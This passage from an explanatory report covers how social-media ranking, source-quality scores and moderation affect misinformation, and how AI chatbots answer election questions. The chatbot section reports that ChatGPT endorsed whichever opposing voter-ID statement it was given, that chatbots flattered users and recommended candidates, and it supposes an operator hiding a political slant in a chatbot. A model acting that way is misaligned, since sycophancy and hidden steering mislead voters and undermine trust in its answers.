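| Repost | 1 | 2% | 2% |
| Like | 0.5 | 4% | 6% |

Rumour: 20 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.03 + 1 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.39

Newspaper: 20 × 0.006 + 5 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.22

The rumour ranks first, although the resident is more likely to like the newspaper's post. Suppose the platform rates each source's quality from 0 to 1, giving the newspaper 0.9 and the account behind the rumour 0.2. It multiplies this rating by a weight, w, and adds the result to the post's score.

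| Weight on quality (w) | Rumour | Newspaper | First in the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.39 | 0.22 | Rumour |
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.31 | Rumour |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.49 | Newspaper |
| 1 | 0.59 | 1.12 | Newspaper |

The order changes when w passes about 0.24, but w can also be too large. At w = 1, the newspaper's article about parking charges in another town would score 0.93 even if its engagement score were only 0.03. It would outrank nearly everything from poorly rated accounts, including accurate posts that the resident would find more useful.

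X's published formula has no such quality term, but its negative weights can have a similar effect. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author read the code with the help of AI, puts the weight on reporting a post at −234. If the model predicted a 1 in 1,000 chance that the resident would report the rumour, the rumour's score would fall by 0.234 to about 0.16, below the newspaper's. However, someone inclined to believe the rumour is unlikely to report it, so the penalty mainly protects people who already doubt it.

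Platforms change these weights often. In 2023 a reply on Twitter counted as much as 27 reposts, according to a formula quoted in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. By August 2026 a reply counted as much as five reposts.

### The misinformation premium

Science Feedback compared October 2025 engagement per follower for accounts that had posted misinformation at least twice and for credible sources such as professional news outlets. It calls the ratio between the two groups' engagement rates the "misinformation premium". The table shows average interactions (likes, comments and shares) per post per 1,000 followers.

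| Platform | Low-credibility accounts | High-credibility accounts | Neither, often opinion | Published premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 8.0 | 0.7 | 3.0 | about 11 |
| X | 11.9 | 1.3 | 18.1 | about 10 |
| Facebook | 4.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | about 9 |
| Instagram | 13.3 | 4.3 | 16.8 | about 4 |
| TikTok | 27.0 | 12.7 | 38.2 | about 2 |
| LinkedIn | 2.2 | 1.6 | 9.6 | no clear difference |

For Facebook and Instagram, the averages imply slightly smaller premiums than the published ones, of about 8 and 3.

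Credible accounts on X averaged about nine times as many followers as low-credibility accounts, but both groups received roughly 1,300 to 1,400 interactions per post. Low-credibility accounts therefore got more engagement per follower. This is common for small accounts, so account size could have explained the difference, but a significant difference remained among accounts with similar follower counts.

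On X, Instagram and TikTok, accounts in neither group drew even more engagement than those that repeatedly posted misinformation. Users there may be responding more to strong opinions or personalities than to falsehood itself. This explanation works less well for YouTube and Facebook, where low-credibility accounts drew far more engagement than either of the other groups.

*Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* (Mosleh, Allen and Rand, 2025) analysed more than 10 million posts with links to news sites, from seven platforms in January 2024. It compared each user's posts with that same user's other posts to control for differences between accounts. Posts linking to one of the lowest-quality sites drew about 7% more engagement than the same user's posts linking to one of the best. Links to lower-quality sites drew more engagement on all seven platforms, including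 those where most of the news leaned left.

The gap between 7% and a factor of ten suggests that most of the extra engagement comes from who is posting and how, rather than from a strong preference for unreliable outlets. But the two studies are not fully comparable, because ratings of linked websites miss false claims that people make in their own words. Mosleh and colleagues also found that the 7% came more from weak engagement with well-known newspapers, such as the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, than from unusually high engagement with low-quality sites. High-quality news still received more engagement in total, because people shared far more of it.

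### What users choose and what algorithms add

Lower-quality sources can do well without a ranking algorithm. Mastodon, one of the seven platforms, shows posts chronologically, and lower-quality links had a particularly strong advantage there. On X, the only platform with data on views, a user's lower-quality links also got more views than their higher-quality ones, but the relationship between quality and views was only a fifth as strong as the one between quality and engagement. X's algorithm may have limited the spread of these posts, or the people who repost them may have few followers.

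*Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022) found a similar gap in search, where participants engaged with more partisan and unreliable news than Google showed them. The study compared the news in their search results with the links they followed and the news they engaged with overall.

Replacing a ranking algorithm with a chronological feed can expose users to more content from untrustworthy sources, as Guess and colleagues found in an experiment with Facebook and Instagram users during the 2020 US election. One likely reason is that Meta's usual ranking demoted some of that content.

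Engagement ranking may still contribute to the spread of misinformation. If users slightly prefer a misleading post, the model learns to predict more reactions to similar posts and shows them to more people, who then react to them too. On X, the audiences of low-credibility accounts grew about 3.5 times as fast as those of credible ones, whereas Science Feedback found no significant difference on most other platforms. That is consistent with amplification by X's algorithm, but it could also reflect who has joined or left the site.

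### Where a quality score could come from

**Expert ratings** are the most direct method. Mosleh and colleagues used scores from 0 to 1 that combine the judgements of fact-checkers, journalists and academics on 11,520 websites. Rounded to the nearest quarter, the BBC and Reuters score 1, the *New York Times* 0.75, Fox News 0.5, Breitbart 0.25 and Infowars 0.

Right-leaning outlets tend to score lower for trustworthiness, and many conservatives see that as evidence of bias. In November 2024 Brendan Carr, who became chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission two months later, told large technology companies that the rating firm NewsGuard was part of a "censorship cartel". NewsGuard says it applies the same criteria to outlets of every political leaning.

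**Ratings by politically balanced groups** can help test whether expert ratings of news outlets are biased. Researchers ask equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats how much they trust each outlet, then average the answers so that neither party dominates. According to Mosleh and colleagues, these averages correlate extremely closely with ratings from fact-checkers and NewsGuard, and also show conservatives sharing lower-quality news. This is good evidence that the experts' politics do not explain the overall pattern, but it cannot show that they rated every outlet fairly. People who distrust all established media may also reject the balanced groups' ratings, because most of the raters trust those media more than they do.

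Both methods disadvantage new and small outlets. Experts may never rate them, and people tend to distrust names they don't recognise. Suppose a reporter starts a news site in Eastmere and posts the correct closing time, with the same engagement score as the newspaper, 0.22. If the platform gives unrated sources a neutral 0.5 and sets w at 0.3, her post scores 0.37, still below the rumour's 0.45. X partly compensates for obscurity. JOPR found that X's code can lift a little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around 15th place in a feed, but the same rule can also benefit a new account spreading rumours.

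**Links between websites** were the basis of PageRank, Google's original method for ranking search results. A link counts as a vote, and votes from important pages count for more:

authority passed on = 0.85 × the linking page's score ÷ the number of links on that page

If the county election office's page has a score of 40 and contains ten links, it passes 3.4 to each page it links to. A blog with a score of 0.1 and ten links passes on 0.0085, so 400 such blogs would have to link to a page to match one link from the election office. This makes the score harder to manipulate, although people still buy and trade links. The score measures prominence more than accuracy, since an article that links to a hoax to debunk it also raises the hoax's score. Scores for notorious sites can therefore differ from expert ratings, and new sites start with scores near zero. Google now combines links with many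 other signals.

Platforms can rank sources by **the user's own choices**, which avoids the need to decide who should judge them. Google lets readers mark preferred outlets, which then appear more often among its top news stories. On X, according to JOPR, posts from accounts a user doesn't follow lose a quarter of their score. This approach respects people's preferences and helps small outlets with loyal readers. But the people who consume the most misinformation are also the most likely to choose sources that experts rate badly, so it helps them least.

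**Bridging scores** apply the idea behind Community Notes to ordinary posts. A language model can predict whether both Republicans and Democrats would find a post valuable, or software can look for qualities such as curiosity, compassion and reasoning. Neither method needs a list of approved outlets, so a new site can rank well immediately, but neither checks whether a post is true. A false post such as "I was sorry to hear the polls close at five today, so please help your neighbours get there" could still score well for compassion. An angry but accurate post about a closed polling station might rank poorly, and people with a genuine grievance could reasonably object to a system that favours calm.

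### Experiments that re-ranked real feeds

Researchers no longer need a platform's permission to test these ideas. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension that intercepted posts on their way to a user's screen and rearranged, replaced or added to them. Between September 2024 and February 2025, they randomly assigned 9,386 Americans to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives on Facebook, X and Reddit:

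| Version of the feed | What changed |
|---|---|
| Uprank bridging | Posts showing qualities such as compassion and reasoning moved up |
| Uprank bridging, downrank toxic | The same, and posts with insults or moral outrage moved down |
| Challenging stereotypes | Posts in which liberals or conservatives take unexpected positions replaced other political posts |
| Diverse approval | Posts that a language model expected both parties to value replaced other political posts |
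| Add news | Stories from 95 credible outlets of varied politics made up as much as 15% of the feed |

Across all five versions, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. That gap has been widening in the United States by about 0.6 points a year, so the change is equivalent to undoing about two and a half years of widening. People felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. Two of the five versions, the one that added news and the one that also moved toxic posts down, had statistically significant effects on polarisation individually.

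The researchers had registered ten main outcomes, and a single positive result among ten can be luck, but all five versions pointed in the same direction and the size of the effect fits earlier work. Stray and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Piccardi and others, in which moving hostile political posts down in people's X feeds for ten days narrowed the gap by 2.1 points. By contrast, Meta's experiments with chronological feeds, fewer reshared posts and fewer like-minded sources had no detectable effect on polarisation. A 2026 study by Gauthier and others also found no detectable effect on polarisation when X users were switched between algorithmic and chronological feeds, although the switch had mixed effects on their political opinions. The replacement for the usual ranking therefore seems to matter more than simply switching it off.

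The effects on time spent were small and varied by platform. Participants spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. A company might therefore be able to change its ranking without losing much business. However, participants reported slightly worse experiences, especially if they received extra news or posts that challenged stereotypes. The added posts came from accounts they had not chosen to follow and may have displaced posts they valued.

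Adding credible news to people's feeds did not measurably improve their knowledge of the news, nor did any other version of the feed. People may have scrolled past the added stories, or the survey may not have measured what they learned. The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones, so a platform-wide change might have larger effects. It could also lead politicians and influencers to post differently, which an experiment on scattered individuals cannot measure.

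### Demotion and the authors who cannot see it

Raising one source in a feed lowers others, but platforms also deliberately demote particular posts and accounts. Facebook said in 2018 that stories rated false by fact-checkers lost about 80% of their future views on average, a figure outsiders could not check. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) found two sudden drops in the share of engagement going to low-quality sources, each when a group of low-quality websites abruptly disappeared from the data. The drops came close in time to broader changes in engagement on Facebook, which suggests a decision by the company, but the data cannot show whether it demoted the sites, blocked them or did something else.

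The effect of demoting a post is hard to predict, even from the code. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* explains that when Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four in 2023, their audiences did not necessarily grow by the same factor, because early reactions affect later predictions. For the same reason, halving a post's score could shrink its audience by much more or much less than half.

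Users complain that platforms demote their posts without telling them, a practice widely known as "shadowbanning". Someone whose post gets 200 views instead of the usual 2,000 cannot tell whether the platform hid it or people found it dull. Asking followers may not help. JOPR reports that X applies 26 more checks to a post when recommending it to people who don't follow its author. Some of these checks are set to catch more spam even if they wrongly flag more posts, so followers may see a legitimate post that X is withholding from everyone else.

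In August 2026 X began testing a tool that lets authors check whether this has happened to them (Bell, 2026, *X is testing a tool*). Begeek's *Les shadowbans de X deviennent plus visibles, sans vraiment devenir plus clairs* (2026) found that the tool mainly provided aggregate statistics in raw data files, which few users would know how to read. Fuller explanations could help people evade the rules, but they would also let wrongly demoted authors recognise the mistake and challenge it.

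### Paying accounts that post misinformation

Several platforms share advertising revenue with popular accounts, so a high place in the feed can also bring in money. Science Feedback looked for signs of these payments among accounts that appeared to meet the platforms' requirements for audience size and activity. It could draw conclusions only about YouTube and Facebook:

| Platform | Eligible low-credibility accounts that appeared to earn money | Eligible high-credibility accounts that appeared to earn money |
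|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 83 of 103 (81%) | 100 of 111 (90%) |
| Facebook | 11 of 51 (22%) | 73 of 144 (51%) |

YouTube seems to make little distinction between credible and low-credibility accounts when paying them. Facebook makes a larger one, although the numbers are small and half of its eligible credible accounts did not appear to earn money either. Science Feedback regards the payments to low-credibility accounts as a failure of the platforms' policies. The criticism is fair for channels that routinely mislead people, such as a monetised YouTube channel whose AI-generated "doctor" made unsupported health claims. It is less convincing for an account with two misleading posts among hundreds of accurate ones, which would also count as low-credibility. A platform could instead withhold revenue from the misleading posts alone.

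Withholding payment leaves a post online, so it restricts speech less than removal does, but it can still threaten a small publisher's survival. It also has no effect on people who spread misinformation for political reasons and don't need the income. In January 2026, Science Feedback asked the six platforms how much revenue each account earned and whether particular posts had contributed to it. None had replied when it published its results.

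## How chatbots answer political questions

A chatbot usually gives one answer instead of a ranked list of links, so its users depend heavily on that answer. In tests in 2026, chatbots reliably rejected familiar election falsehoods but did worse on practical questions about voting, often leaving out a step or giving an outdated rule.

### How many people ask

Van Green (2026) reports in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* that 8% of US adults were using chatbots for information about the election in October. Of that group, 76% wanted candidates' positions and 71% wanted to check something they had heard, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). Forty percent of the group, or about 3% of all adults, asked about registration, polling places or postal voting.

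In 2025, 9% of US adults got news from chatbots often or sometimes, according to Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that the share has risen slightly since then. It also reports that 57% of those who ever get news this way say they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes, though this counts only the errors they notice.

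Far more people see AI answers without opening a chatbot. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of Americans say they see these summaries at least sometimes.

### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose a woman who moved to Eastmere last month asks a chatbot whether she can vote by post. The model first has to interpret the question. She hasn't mentioned that her registration is still at her old address, so a literal answer may leave out the step she needs most, updating her registration.

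The model also determines whether the chatbot searches the web or answers from its training. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), published by the research institute ISD, examined 2,400 answers from six models about voting in ten US states. Some answers to practical questions cited no sources, probably because the model had not searched. Only a third of these answers without sources were complete, and among those in Spanish, fewer than a tenth were.

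If the model does search, it has to find the right page. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC news. The best four answered more than 90% correctly. In a side test, switching off web search cut accuracy from 89–97% to 51–61%.

Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) breaks down the 1,497 wrong answers. In 39% of them, the chatbot found no page that was relevant enough. In another 33%, it relied on a related page that contained different facts. For example, BBC Hindi had reported that Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant sailors. One chatbot found an English-language industry site that put the figure at 10–12%, and answered 10%. When chatbots found the right page, they almost always extracted the right answer.

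For the voter in Eastmere, the wrong page might be the county's 2024 instructions. Five of the six models made a similar mistake about Arizona's deadline for voters to fix a mismatched signature on a postal ballot. They gave the old limit of five business days after the election, but the limit for 2026 was five calendar days. With an election on Tuesday 3 November, the deadline was Sunday 8 November, so a voter who followed the old rule could have been two days late.

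The model then condenses what it has found, and it can drop an exception. Utah asks voters to write four identifying digits on a postal ballot, but officials can still verify the signature if the digits are missing. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the fallback. When they asked three broader questions about postal voting, only 9 of 36 answers mentioned the digits, and only 4 of those 9 explained the fallback.

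Finally, the chatbot adds citations, which may not support the text. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* cites a study in which about one in nine claims in Google's AI summaries lacked support from the cited pages. States United's *AI and Elections* cites another study of the same product, commissioned by the New York Times, with error rates of 37% to 56% for unsupported answers. The two results look far apart, but the first counts claims and the second counts answers. If each claim has a one-in-nine chance of lacking support, then for an answer with n claims

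chance of at least one unsupported claim = 1 − (8/9)ⁿ

This gives 38% for an answer with four claims and 56% for one with seven.

### Rejecting a false claim

The Brennan Center's researchers posed as people who sympathised with election conspiracy theories, such as rigged voting machines or mass voter fraud, and kept pressing when a chatbot disagreed. Every chatbot disputed every theory. Lawrence Norden told Hendrix that this surprised him, because chatbots tend to end up agreeing with their users. Many flattered the questioner, for instance by praising their patriotism, but still presented the facts. Norden thinks this approach may persuade suspicious people better than a blunt correction.

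The same answers contained many smaller mistakes. One in three had a factual error, and one in three had a broken link or misleading citation. Some links were broken because the Trump administration had taken down the government pages they pointed to.

De la Fuente and colleagues also found that chatbots usually refuted false or misleading claims. They wrote five leading questions for each state, based on such claims about subjects like non-citizen voting and drop boxes. The models refuted the claim in 91% of their English answers and affirmed it in 4 of 300. No model affirmed more than 4% of the claims. A language model scored the answers, and analysts checked a 5% sample of the scores.

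NPR tested six chatbots with 30 questions, written with NewsGuard, about 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them had spread since December 2025. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. All six chatbots challenged that premise, and across all the questions they debunked the false story about three quarters of the time.

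NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed it accurately, and reached the right conclusion. It classed mixed answers as "muddled" and counted them as failures. Meta AI, for example, repeated an invented report about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France and raised doubts only in the sixth paragraph of its answer.

NPR then compared how often chatbots and AI summaries failed outright with how often search engines did, counting a search as a failure if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. Chatbots failed less often than the search engines, but the AI summaries above search results failed more often. Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of the stories, while Google's debunked most of them. People are more likely to see an AI summary than a chatbot answer because the summary appears without their asking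 for it.

Suzgun and colleagues tested subtler falsehoods by changing one detail of a real news event in each question, such as who had said something. The four chatbots they tested answered 88–96% of the unaltered questions correctly, but their accuracy on the altered ones ranged from 19% for GPT-5 to 70% for Grok 4. Recognising the false detail did not guarantee a correct answer. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false premises but gave the right final answer only 55% of the time, whereas Grok 4 flagged fewer but more often found the correct facts anyway.

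These results are consistent if chatbots depend heavily on existing debunks. Journalists and officials have refuted the rigged-machine theory for years, but nobody has published a correction of a name that a user has just misremembered. Norden is hopeful because election rumours reuse old themes. A chatbot can probably recognise the theme of a new story about ballot stuffing in Eastmere, even if it can't yet check the details.

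### Giving voters instructions

For practical questions, de la Fuente and colleagues used official sources to compile checklists of everything a voter would need to know. In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete. Another 16% were incomplete, 6% were outdated and 6% were wrong in some other way (the figures are rounded). GPT-5.5 did best, at 89%, and Meta's Muse Spark worst, at 61%. Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for election day. Some answers wrongly suggested that anyone could return another voter's ballot, which is a crime in some states.

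The share of answers that were accurate and complete was 55% in Spanish, 16 points lower than in English. Omissions accounted for nearly two thirds of the gap. On the basic question "Can I vote by mail?", 77% of the answers were complete in English, compared with 42% in Spanish.

Practical questions are harder partly because the answer has more parts. To reject a conspiracy theory, a chatbot needs one correct verdict. Suppose instead that a voter needs six facts, including a deadline, an address and an identification rule, and that the chatbot has a 95% chance of getting each one right. The chance of a complete answer is

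0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74

A chatbot that is equally good at both tasks would therefore look much worse at the second. The second task also has fewer sources. Hundreds of articles may refute a national conspiracy theory, but only a few pages explain a new rule in one state, and older pages may still contradict them.

The 29% failure rate is not an estimate for all American voters. The researchers chose states with recent rule changes or disputes, asked each question once, and accessed five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may lack the consumer apps' safeguards. They tested in June, so the results do not reflect any later improvements.

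States United used a narrower measure of accuracy and got better results. In autumn 2025 it found factual errors in 6.9% of Google AI's answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT's. In early 2026 it found none in 402 responses about three states. However, ChatGPT mentioned a state's official election website in only 39.4% of its answers, and Google AI did so in 55.6% of its written summaries. During the study, Google began replacing many election summaries with lists of links without explanatory text.

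ChatGPT referred people to an official site in 88.2% of its answers about their nearest polling place, which it could not identify without knowing where they lived. It did so in 33.6% of answers to other questions, although a link would have been just as easy to add. Its lists of candidates for governor were incomplete in 88.9% of answers. These lists were not counted as factual errors because everyone they named was running.

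### Why reported failure rates run from 0% to 90%

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU and BBC, 2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters rated 2,709 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often with sourcing (31%) or accuracy (20%). The BBC had run a similar test some months before, and the share of BBC-rated answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. Both rounds used older models. The questions asked the chatbots to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which probably produced more sourcing problems than ordinary questions would.

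*Introducing NewsBench* describes a larger test by Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems. The company asked four chatbots 3,136 questions about the news, and AI judges scored the answers for accuracy, neutrality and sources. According to Bloomberg Law, nearly 36% of the answers about elections had a factual error and 90% failed at least one of the three checks. The AI judges agreed with a panel of human experts 86% of the time, so some of the failures may be the judges' mistakes.

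In October 2026 the consultancy Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots for a non-profit organisation. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and that 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

| Test | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
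|---|---|---|
| States United, early 2026 | A verifiable factual error | 0% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, practical questions in English | Outdated or wrong information | 12% |
| Dewey Square Group | Outdated or inaccurate information | 13.9% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, practical questions in English | The same, or an important omission | 29% |
| Brennan Center, conspiracy theories | At least one factual error | about 33% |
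| Forum AI, election questions | At least one factual error | nearly 36% |
| EBU and BBC, 2025 news questions | A significant problem of any kind | 45% |
| Brennan Center, conspiracy theories | A factual error or a bad citation | 50% |
| Forum AI, election questions | A factual error, slant or a poor source | 90% |

The two tests that counted outdated or wrong voting instructions produced almost the same figure, 12% and 13.9%. Much of the remaining difference between tests comes from their scoring rules. In Forum AI's test, 90% of the election answers failed and 36% contained a factual error, so about 54% failed only on slant or sources. Its questions also covered contested subjects that call for long answers, which have more room for mistakes than an answer about a registration date.

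For voters, the most useful estimate of plainly bad instructions is 12% to 14%. The 29% of answers rated "incomplete" also matter because, by the researchers' definition, an incomplete answer could lead to a rejected ballot or a missed deadline.

Error rates also differ widely between chatbots. Across all news topics, Forum AI found errors in 9% of ChatGPT's answers, 25% of Gemini's, 41% of Claude's and 43% of Grok's. Dewey Square Group found wrong or outdated voting information in about one in ten of ChatGPT's answers and one in three of Claude's. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed some of the findings reported with that test. Companies replace their models every few months, so these rankings may not last.

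Chatbots also answer election questions incorrectly outside the United States. Democracy Works' *Democracy's AI-Fueled Information Challenge* reports that they got 34% of election questions wrong before Scotland's election in May 2026.

### Data voids and sites written for chatbots

A data void is a topic on which few reliable pages exist, so unreliable ones fill search results and chatbot answers. Propagandists can create one by inventing an event, because honest reporters will not have written about it. They can then publish the story on dozens of sites. Chatbots that find the story can spread it even if almost no one visits those sites.

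Suppose ten pages mention a rumour about an Eastmere poll worker, eight of them are copies from one propaganda network, and a chatbot reads five at random. It would miss both reliable pages 22% of the time. If officials and local reporters published eight more accurate pages, the chance of missing every reliable page would fall below 1%. Real search tools don't choose at random, but the example shows how a few more accurate pages can make a chatbot much less likely to read only propaganda.

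Some evidence suggests that this tactic works. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* reports that NewsGuard found ten leading models repeating claims from a set of Russian-seeded sites about a third of the time. NPR cites a working paper by Morgan Wack in which AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones were scarce. In NPR's own test, Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in answers that failed to debunk a story. The sources may have misled Claude, or both the failures and the citations may have occurred on topics nobody else had covered.

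Governments can also influence what models learn in training. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more favourable answers about China's government and leaders when asked in Chinese than in English. The researchers attribute this to the Chinese government's control of Chinese-language media and found similar patterns in other countries with little press freedom.

Other evidence suggests that propaganda sites have had little effect on election answers in the United States. De la Fuente and colleagues found that 60% of the citations in answers to practical questions were to government sources and about 25% were to civic non-profits. They found no sign that anyone had successfully manipulated the models' training data. Citations are weak evidence about training, though, because they show which pages a chatbot retrieved, not which texts it was trained on.

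The results also depend on the subject. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes two news researchers who found that chatbots cited partisan websites in seemingly neutral summaries about candidates. De la Fuente and colleagues saw no such tendency, but their practical questions were about voting procedures, which many official pages cover.

Counting links to propaganda can exaggerate its influence. Forum AI found that 15% of all answers, and 35% of those on foreign policy, cited at least one outlet controlled by a foreign state. Some of these citations are hard to defend, such as Claude citing China's *Global Times* in answer to a question about the US system of government. But a chatbot may cite a state outlet to explain where a falsehood came from. When NPR asked ChatGPT about a petition against Taiwan's president, it responded that the reported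 number of signatures seemed to come from Chinese state media.

Reliable publishers can unintentionally make data voids worse by restricting AI companies from collecting their articles. They have good reason to want payment for their work, but a chatbot that respects their restrictions has fewer trustworthy pages to draw on. The BBC, for example, requires AI companies to get permission. In the test on BBC news, Grok linked to the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, while Claude never did. Stanford HAI suggests that differences in how companies treat such restrictions explain much of this gap.

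### Taking sides and avoiding the facts

If the voter in Eastmere asks when the polls close, a fair answer is 8 p.m., no matter how many people insist that it is 5 p.m. If she asks whether voters should have to show identification, the answer depends partly on how she weighs security against convenience, so the chatbot should set out the main arguments. Many questions involve both facts and values. For example, evidence can show whether an identification law reduces turnout, but not how large a reduction is acceptable.

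Developers test chatbots for political slant by comparing their answers to matched questions. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes giving a model pairs of requests on the same subject from opposite political viewpoints and checking whether it helps both sides equally well. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (OpenAI, 2025) describes also checking whether answers present a political opinion as the model's own, cover only one side, or amplify the user's slant.

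Forum AI gave chatbots two opposing statements, "voter ID laws protect democracy" and "voter ID laws threaten democracy". Claude and Gemini discussed both without endorsing either. Grok took the conservative position both times. ChatGPT agreed with whichever statement it received, telling each user what they seemed to want to hear, so a test that averaged its two answers would find no political lean.

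Almost a quarter of all answers in the test failed the neutrality check. ChatGPT's failures leaned left about 16 times as often as right, Claude's 13 times and Gemini's 5 times, while Grok's leaned right 4 times as often as left. These ratios describe the direction of each chatbot's failures, not how often it failed.

Matched questions also rest on the assumption that the two sides deserve similar answers. That is reasonable for arguments about voter ID laws, but not for the claims "thousands of non-citizens voted in Nevada" and "no evidence shows that thousands of non-citizens voted in Nevada". A chatbot that treated those two claims as equally plausible would pass a crude neutrality test but misinform the voter, an error known as false balance.

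Some models hedge much more than others. De la Fuente and colleagues classed as ambiguous 22% of Muse Spark's English answers to misleading claims, 18% of Gemini's, and no more than 4% of any other model's. Hedging can be reasonable. Five of the six models failed to refute a claim about "ballot harvesting", the collection of other people's ballots, in North Carolina. State officials ordered a new congressional election after an operative illegally collected absentee ballots in 2018, so a flat denial could also have misled people.

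In the October survey, 40% of people who used chatbots for election information sought suggestions on how to decide whom to vote for. When NPR pressed five chatbots for such suggestions, four listed candidates to support, according to Bot Mutiny.

### A slant that users do not notice

A company or government could instruct a chatbot to favour one side without telling users. Someone who saw only their own conversations would probably not notice. Testers could expose the slant by asking matched questions about each side, unless the operator switched it on only for certain users.

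Even a small effect on each person could matter, because a popular chatbot has many users. About half of American adults use chatbots. If all of these users had chatbots with the same hidden slant, and it moved their support for a ballot measure by an average of 2 percentage points, support among all adults would move by about 1 point, which could decide a very close vote. The 2-point figure is an assumption, and people may hold firmer views about parties and candidates than about a single measure.

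Suzgun and colleagues cite experiments by Hackenburg and others in which conversational AI shifted political attitudes mainly by supplying large amounts of information. In these experiments, the methods that made the AI more persuasive also made its statements less accurate.

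## Wrongly restricted speech: error rates, bias and the law

Every method of identifying misinformation misses some false posts and flags some legitimate ones (false positives). Because most posts are legitimate, even a fairly accurate method can produce many false positives.

### What a 5% error rate does to a million posts

Suppose a platform runs a million posts through a detector that catches 90% of false posts and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. The probability that a flagged post is false depends on how many of the million posts are false.

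| | If 10% of posts are false | If 1% of posts are false |
|---|---|---|
| False posts | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| False posts flagged | 90,000 | 9,000 |
| True posts | 900,000 | 990,000 |
| True posts flagged | 45,000 | 49,500 |
| Share of flags that are right | 67% | 15% |

Both columns are realistic. Science Feedback found misinformation in 10.6% of the widely seen posts on contested topics it sampled from X, but misinformation makes up a far smaller share of everything people see. Most of this detector's flags would therefore be right on posts about vaccines and war, but most would be wrong across the whole feed.

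A second check makes a flag much more reliable. This detector is 18 times as likely to flag a false post as a true one (90% ÷ 5%), so each flag multiplies the odds that a post is false by 18. If 10% of posts are false, the detector's flag raises those odds from 1:9 to 2:1. If a human reviewer with the same error rates also flags the post, the odds rise to 36:1, a 97% probability that it is false. If 1% of posts are false, the probability after both flags is only 77%.

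The second check also lets more falsehoods through, since the two together catch 81% of false posts instead of 90%. The calculation assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, but the second check adds very little if the reviewer takes the same jokes literally.

Platforms rarely publish their error rates. When Meta ended its American fact-checking programme in January 2025, it estimated that one or two of every ten removals might have been mistakes. That estimate covered removals under all of its rules, including those on nudity and spam, and Meta did not give a separate figure for misinformation.

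### How sure a platform should be before it acts

Whether 67% is good enough depends on what happens next. Let p be the probability that a post is false, C_wrong the cost of acting against a legitimate post, and C_miss the cost of leaving a false one alone. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_wrong, because it does harm only if the post is legitimate. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Acting is the better choice when

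p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_wrong

which rearranges to

p > C_wrong ÷ (C_wrong + C_miss)

If wrongly removing a post is nine times as bad as missing a false one, the platform should be at least 90% sure a post is false before removing it. If labelling a true post is as bad as leaving a false one unlabelled, being 50% sure is enough to add a label. A flag that is right 67% of the time could therefore justify a label but not removal, and one that is right 15% of the time could justify neither.

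The harm from each kind of error depends on the circumstances. A false closing time for polling stations does most of its damage within hours, and people who miss the vote cannot vote later, so C_miss is high and the threshold falls. But if the power cut in Eastmere was real, hiding the warning could also stop people from voting. C_wrong is then high as well, and the platform would do better to phone the election office than to rely on a percentage.

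The formula does not determine how much worse it is to remove a true statement than to leave up a false one, and people disagree about this. Someone who thinks a free society must tolerate a hundred lies to protect one true statement would set the removal threshold at 99% certainty that a statement is false. Much of the argument over moderation is about how to weigh these two errors, although the two sides often argue as if they disagreed about facts.

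### Satire, disputed science and claims that come back

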